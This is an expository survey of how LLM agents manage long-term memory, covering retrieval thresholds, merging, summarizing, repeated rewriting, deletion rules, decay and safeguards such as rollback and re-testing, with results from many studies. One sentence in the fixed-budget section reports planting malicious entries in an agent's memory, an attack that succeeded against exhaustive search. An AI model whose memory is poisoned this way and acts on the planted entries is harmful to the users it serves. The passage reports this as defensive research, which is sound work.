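Agents sometimes do better when they retrieve nothing. In the ten-environment comparison, DeepSeek solved 93.8% of the simple web tasks in Miniwob++ without memory, but between 62.5% and 64.6% with each of the four memory methods. LifeMem's environment filter did not prevent the drop, because the harmful material came from the same environment as the tasks.

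If no entry passes MemRL's similarity threshold, the agent gets no memory text and relies on the model alone. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) kept this rule when it adapted MemRL to physics puzzles. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold separately for each benchmark so that about a fifth of all pairs of task descriptions would pass, which gave 0.62 on ALFWorld and 0.25 on Humanity's Last Exam. The threshold can't be calibrated this way when future tasks are unknown, and one value may not suit them all.

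MemRL's forgetting rate rose from 4.1% to 7.3% when Zhang and colleagues removed the threshold and the rescaling of scores together, so the threshold's separate effect is unknown. Abstaining from retrieval can at best return the agent to its performance without memory. It can't bring back a hidden entry, and a threshold on similarity won't exclude a misleading record that closely resembles the task, as the bowl record did.

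### Reading more

The model can also reach an entry ranked fourth by reading the top four entries. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* tested how the benefit of reading more depends on the amount stored. It kept different fractions of ten long conversations and let the model read either 512 or 2,048 tokens of retrieved text when answering the LoCoMo questions. Answers were scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

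Reading four times as much added 0.89 points with one-eighth of the history stored and 3.82 points with all of it stored. The gains differ by 2.93 points (95% interval 2.06 to 4.02), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. On 100 questions from a similar benchmark, LongMemEval, the same increase in reading raised accuracy from 35% to 44% with the full history stored.

Reading more cannot help when the store lacks the answer, as a small store often does. A full store usually has the answer, but more material competes for the first 512 tokens. An agent whose store keeps growing may therefore need to read more to keep finding what it could find before. However, this test covered question answering on a frozen history and did not measure whether reading more restores an old skill.

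Reading more entries also adds distraction. Entries further down the ranking are less likely to be the one the agent needs, but no less likely to mislead the model, since they tend to fit the task less well. At some point, the expected harm of reading another entry outweighs the expected benefit. As the pool grows, the needed entry tends to rank lower, so the agent has to read more potentially distracting entries to reach it.

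The point at which retrieving more entries stops helping depends on the kind of memory. On LoCoMo, accuracy was still rising at 50 entries, probably because a reader can easily ignore an irrelevant fact. On a computer-science and AI subset of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving three entries worked better than retrieving one or five. For LifeMem on ALFWorld, retrieving four trajectories instead of two raised success from 56.7% to 58.2%, and retrieving eight brought no further gain.

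## Merging, rewriting and deleting entries

Filters and better rankings don't change the pool, so an old entry competes with more entries as new ones are added. An agent can instead merge, rewrite or delete entries. This can bring an old entry back into the top k by removing the entries that outranked it. But it can also destroy the old entry's text, and a better retriever can only recover entries that are still stored.

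The main ways of changing the pool differ in what they leave behind:

| Change | What survives | Can it be undone? | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | One copy | Little to undo if the copies match | Frees places in the top k | Frees places in the top k |
| Merging | One entry built from several | Only if the originals remain | Can blur when each lesson applies | One clear lesson can replace many |
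| Summarizing | The gist | Only if the source remains | Loses details they may need | General lessons may transfer |
| Rewriting by a language model | The latest version | Only from a saved version | Errors can build up | Often helps at first |
| Decay of retrieval priority | All the text | Yes, by restoring the priority | Unused entries sink in the ranking | Recent entries rise |
| Expiry | The text, if the system only deactivates it | Until the system erases it | Entries drop out after a fixed time | Fewer competitors |
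| Deletion | Only traces in other entries | Only from a backup | An ability may go for good | Fewer competitors |

### Duplicates and merged lessons

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, used in IBM's products, that writes one to three short lessons per episode. Several tasks produced the same lesson about paginated results, and copies of it filled the top k retrieved lessons. So the system now merges two lessons, but only if following one amounts to following the other. This reduced 290 lessons to 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson.

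An earlier version asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules and got 12. On 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 79.8% without memory, 82.7% with the 12 rules and 89.3% with all 191 guidelines. All the guidelines were in the prompt, so no retrieval was involved. The short list had lost useful content, probably including many lessons that had come up only once.

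*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky et al., 2026) compared removing near-duplicates with merging clusters of messages into summaries, using 500 LongMemEval questions about past chats. Searching the raw conversation gave 78.4% accuracy. Removing near-duplicates gave 76.8%, which is within the margin of error, but merging gave 48.4%. On questions about something the assistant had said, merging cut accuracy from 94.6% to 39.3%.

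Deciding which entries are duplicates is the hard part of merging. "Put a bowl in the fridge" and "put a clean bowl in the fridge" have a high similarity score but need different actions. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) argues that a memory with limited space should preserve the distinctions that matter for action, which fits Jayaram and colleagues' rule better than a threshold on wording. In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) set a high threshold because a false merge irreversibly combines two different things, while a missed duplicate wastes some space and a later pass can still catch it.

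### What summaries leave out

*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) measures what an agent gains and loses by storing short facts instead of conversation. For example, if a speaker calls a novel gripping, the system records that she read it but drops "gripping". The paper compares this fact-based memory with a search of the original transcript, using 1,985 LoCoMo questions.

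On four of the five question types, the facts gave 71.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the transcript, and used 34% less text. Most of the lead came from questions about dates, because the system turns phrases such as "two weekends ago" into actual dates when it stores them. The lead was 9.6 points when the expected answer had one or two words, and it disappeared when the answer had nine or more. On the fifth type, where many of the expected answers are long paraphrases, the facts scored 35.9% and the transcript 50.4%.

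The system keeps the original messages and shows the model those behind the five top-ranked facts, so the agent can still recover the word "gripping", but only if the right fact ranks in the top five. If the system had discarded the transcript, the same wrong answers would reflect a permanent loss.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, tested this difference on a small scale. An agent using a model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document containing twelve facts. In one version, the agent repeatedly replaced its memory with a new summary, and in the other it kept every passage in an archive and searched it. Recall was about 95% with the archive and between 33% and 56% with the summaries, and it was lowest when the agent summarized most often.

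They also give a lower limit on errors when a memory holds too little information:

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here $P_e$ is the chance of a wrong answer, $H(Y \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, $B$ is the memory's size in bits, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. With 1,024 equally likely answers and a memory of 5 bits, the agent must be wrong at least 40% of the time. The bound also applies to real summaries, which are far larger than 5 bits.

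### Repeated rewriting

Many agents have a language model revise their memory after every task or batch of tasks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested several such systems, including Agent Workflow Memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE. Their main tests used experience that should have been helpful, such as expert demonstrations and correct solutions. They also put the whole memory in the prompt, so top-k retrieval could not leave any of it out.

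Memory usually helped at first and then got worse. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked at about step 20 and fell through step 100, sometimes below the score without memory. On WebShop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with workflows drawn from 8 examples, but 20% of the time with workflows drawn from 128, the same as with no memory.

One of the paper's tests used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from small coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. It then rewrote its memory after each puzzle, with the correct solution available, and after ten rounds its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 53%. When it built the memory from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

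The drop from 100% probably overstates the harm, because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and it might fail some of them on another try. Their repeated experiment is more reliable. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten rounds. The loss of about 20 points is still large compared with the variation between runs, which was only about 5 points.

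They also let four models manage their own memory through a coding agent, which could inspect, revise and delete anything in it:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Chance probably explains part of each drop from the peak. Compared with no memory, two models ended 10 points worse, one ended with the same score, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points better. So rewriting doesn't always end in a net loss, but it can even for stronger models.

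To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| Update rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete, but never edit | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw trajectories | 76.6% |

The paper calls editing existing entries the most damaging step, but banning edits and deletions recovered only 6.8 points. Hiding the old entries as well recovered another 20, so the model seems to have spread its early mistakes mainly by reading them as it wrote new lessons. Allowing deletion also helped, by 14 points, presumably because the model could remove some of its bad lessons.

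Raw trajectories also worked well elsewhere. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with all the trajectories in its prompt, compared with 79% using ACE, 65% using Agent Workflow Memory and 58% using Dynamic Cheatsheet. Results on AppWorld were closer, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE beat every set of trajectories. These agents didn't have to retrieve the trajectories, so the results don't show that raw trajectories stay easy to find in a large pool.

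Rewriting entries for one task can also hurt performance on another. As the model distilled more experience from one of two related ALFWorld tasks, plain placing and clean-and-place, its lessons lost the conditions under which they applied and increasingly misled it on the other. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that merged lessons from every task into one set finished 203 points behind one that wrote new lessons for each task. The shared set also accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast.

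### Deleting by use or by results

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied simpler pools, in which entries can be added or deleted but not edited. Their three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, answered questions about health records, planned driving routes and identified network attacks. When a stored task closely resembled the current one, the agent tended to copy the stored answer, including any mistakes. If the agent then stored its new answer, those mistakes could spread further.

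The table shows success rates, with the final number of entries in brackets.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never add anything | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Add only good results | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Also delete rarely retrieved entries | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
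| Also delete entries that led to poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Use both deletion rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Choosing what to store mattered most. Deleting rarely retrieved entries saved a lot of space but hardly changed accuracy. Deleting entries with poor results raised accuracy for all three agents.

These gains depend on knowing which results were good. Xiong and colleagues checked answers against the correct ones, which a deployed agent usually can't do. When a language model judged the results instead, deleting entries based on their record lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

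They also sorted the health and driving tasks into three groups and presented one group after another. Performance generally stayed close to its level without this shift in tasks. The test shows that agents can still learn new tasks when entries are deleted, but it does not show how deletion affects performance on old tasks, because the agents never went back to the first group.

### Whether pruning brings old entries back

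Xiong and colleagues' two deletion rules suggest that pruning can improve access when it removes entries that the agent often retrieves. Deleting such an entry frees a place in the top k, which helps if the entry's advice was bad. Deleting an entry that the agent never retrieves doesn't free a place.

Deleting a random share of the pool doesn't help much either. In the earlier example, an old entry had a 0.3% chance of staying in the top three after 1,000 new entries were added. Deleting 100 of the new entries at random raises that chance to only 0.6%.

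Rusu and colleagues pruned a pool of about this proportion. They stored 500 chat histories in one graph of 27,021 nodes and gave each node a score:

$$0.35\,\text{recency} + 0.25\,\text{frequency} + 0.20\,\text{links} + 0.20\,\text{newness}$$

A node's recency halves with every 90 days without use, and its newness halves every 1,000 conversation turns. Deleting every node that scored below 0.10 removed 9.8% of the graph. Word overlap with the correct answers stayed at 0.29, and the share of answers that a model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, which could easily be chance.

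In the same study, 45.4% of answers were correct when each question had its own graph, so putting all the histories together had lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Pruning recovered none of this loss. It did save space with little further loss of accuracy, but Rusu and colleagues didn't compare it with deleting nodes at random, so it's unclear whether their score is a good way to choose which nodes to delete.

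Heavier pruning clearly reduced accuracy in Kerestecioglu and colleagues' longer test, which had 475 chat sessions per question. Accuracy was 71.2% with the full history, 70.1% with the store limited to 200,000 tokens, and 65.6%, 49.2% and 38.8% with limits of 115,000, 50,000 and 25,000 tokens. The agents with pruned stores read 35 entries per question, while the one with the full history read only ten, so reading more entries did not make up for what pruning had removed.

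Edogun and colleagues use decay, which leaves the text in place. Each fact starts with a weight of 1, which falls with the number of turns t since the agent last retrieved it:

$$w = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\, e^{-0.15k}$$

where k is the number of past retrievals. For an ordinary fact $\lambda_0$ is 0.05, so its weight drops below 0.1 after 46 turns, or after 206 if the agent has retrieved it ten times. The fact then moves to an archive. Using these weights to rank facts made the answer reachable 5.3 points less often, so they turned that feature off. They also found no benefit in searching the archive only when the main store had nothing convincing, and now search both every time. Their results therefore give no reason to think that pushing old facts down the ranking helps an agent find what it needs.

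### A fixed memory budget

Some agents must delete entries because they run on a phone or robot with little memory. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding et al., 2026) tested an agent whose later tasks partly conflict with its earlier ones. The paper's method ranks entries by estimated value minus estimated harm, divided by size, and keeps the highest-ranked ones that fit.

| Method (Qwen2.5-3B) | Memory | Accuracy |
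|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, prefer fresh entries | 287 KB | 52.8% |
| Keep the most recently used | 107 KB | 55.4% |
| Keep the most recent | 107 KB | 55.6% |
| Wu and colleagues' score | 107 KB | 60.5% |
| Keep everything, search exhaustively | 287 KB | 62.1% |

Forgetting did improve on the first method, but the agent in the last row, which kept everything and searched it exhaustively, did at least as well. Much of the apparent benefit of forgetting therefore came from compensating for poor retrieval, which an agent with enough memory could fix without deleting anything. Deletion also improved security. When Wu and colleagues planted malicious entries, the attacks always succeeded against the exhaustive search and never against their forgetting method.

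Their score could undervalue entries from old tasks. Part of an entry's value is its similarity to a running average of recent queries, and an old query's share of that average shrinks with every new one. If each new query leaves 95% of the previous average in place (a figure I chose for illustration), then after 60 queries about a new task, the old ones make up about 5% of it. The score also penalizes entries that are far from the current kind of task. Wu and colleagues argue that forgetting does little harm because a frozen model keeps its skills. The model does keep the skills in its weights, but the agent can still lose what it knows only from its pool.

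### Outdated entries and rare ones

An agent should stop relying on advice that has become wrong and keep advice that is right but seldom needed. Rules based on an entry's age or use can easily confuse the two.

Suppose a household robot defrosts the freezer once a year, and one entry in its memory reminds it to open the drain first. Another entry says that the bowls are in the left cabinet, but someone moved them last week. The robot retrieved the bowl entry yesterday, but it hasn't used the freezer entry since writing it a year and 5,000 turns ago.

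Under Rusu and colleagues' formula, recency alone gives the bowl entry about 0.35, well above the cut-off of 0.10. The freezer entry gets 0.02 for recency and less than 0.01 for newness, so it is kept only if its links and past use add at least 0.07. The robot may well keep the wrong advice and delete the right advice. A rule that deletes rarely retrieved entries would lead to the same mistake.

Judging entries by their results works better here. The bowl entry will soon collect failures, and Xiong and colleagues' rule doesn't delete any entry that the agent hasn't retrieved often enough to judge. But a good entry can also collect failures on tasks it doesn't suit, which is a problem for MemRL's usefulness scores too. Xiong and colleagues' rule may then delete the entry, whereas MemRL would only lower its ranking, which is easier to reverse.

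A lesson's frequency is also weak evidence that it is right. One of Jayaram and colleagues' most common guidelines, drawn from many episodes, was to keep fetching pages until one came back with fewer items than the limit. But the agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. Rewording the guideline by hand raised success on the hardest tasks from 66.7% to 73.0%.

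*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends that when a fact changes, the agent mark the old claim as no longer current instead of erasing it. Whether a claim is still true is separate from whether the agent can retrieve it. The robot could mark the left cabinet as the bowls' old location, while the freezer entry, which is still true, would need no change.

### Safeguards

Keeping the source episodes has the most evidence behind it. Colaco and Lahjouji's archive preserved far more facts than summaries that each replaced the one before, and Zhang and colleagues' agents did well when they kept raw episodes. Neither experiment tested whether linking a summary to its source helps an agent recover an old task. Correcting or deleting an episode does not correct the summaries a model has already written from it, but such links show which ones need rechecking.

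Software can easily lose these links. An early version of Jayaram and colleagues' system accidentally dropped the count of lessons behind each guideline. They now check automatically that the counts still add up to the original number of lessons. *Use and Disuse* (2026) relies instead on a prompt with instructions to retell past events more briefly each time but never to shorten the knowledge extracted from them. A prompt alone can't guarantee that the model will comply.

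When it's unclear whether an entry will be useful again, hiding it is safer than deleting it. Jayaram and colleagues keep all guidelines in storage and filter them when the agent needs them. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 51.2% of tasks with all 199 of its guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. This is good evidence for selecting guidelines at the point of use, although Jayaram and colleagues didn't test what happens when an old task returns.

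Saving earlier versions of the memory pool would let an agent reverse a bad update, and text takes little space to store. Ding and colleagues list rollback as an underused safeguard, along with checking a lesson before it becomes a lasting rule. The studies here don't measure how often restoring an earlier pool brings back a lost ability.

Re-testing old tasks before accepting an update is the most direct protection, but it is also the least studied. An agent could apply the update to a copy of its pool, try some saved problems from each earlier task with memory writing switched off, and keep the old pool if the scores fall. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, stopping near peak performance would have kept much of the gain that later rewriting destroyed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that growing skill libraries tend to lack such tests, and none of the experiments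 above used one to decide whether to accept an update.

A small test would miss many losses. An update might lower success on an old task from 80% to 70%. With 50 problems and independent attempts, the standard error of the difference is between 8 and 9 points, almost as large as the loss. If the agent compares each version only with the one before it, several such losses could go unnoticed one after another. Comparing each version with the best earlier one as well would make a slow decline easier to catch.
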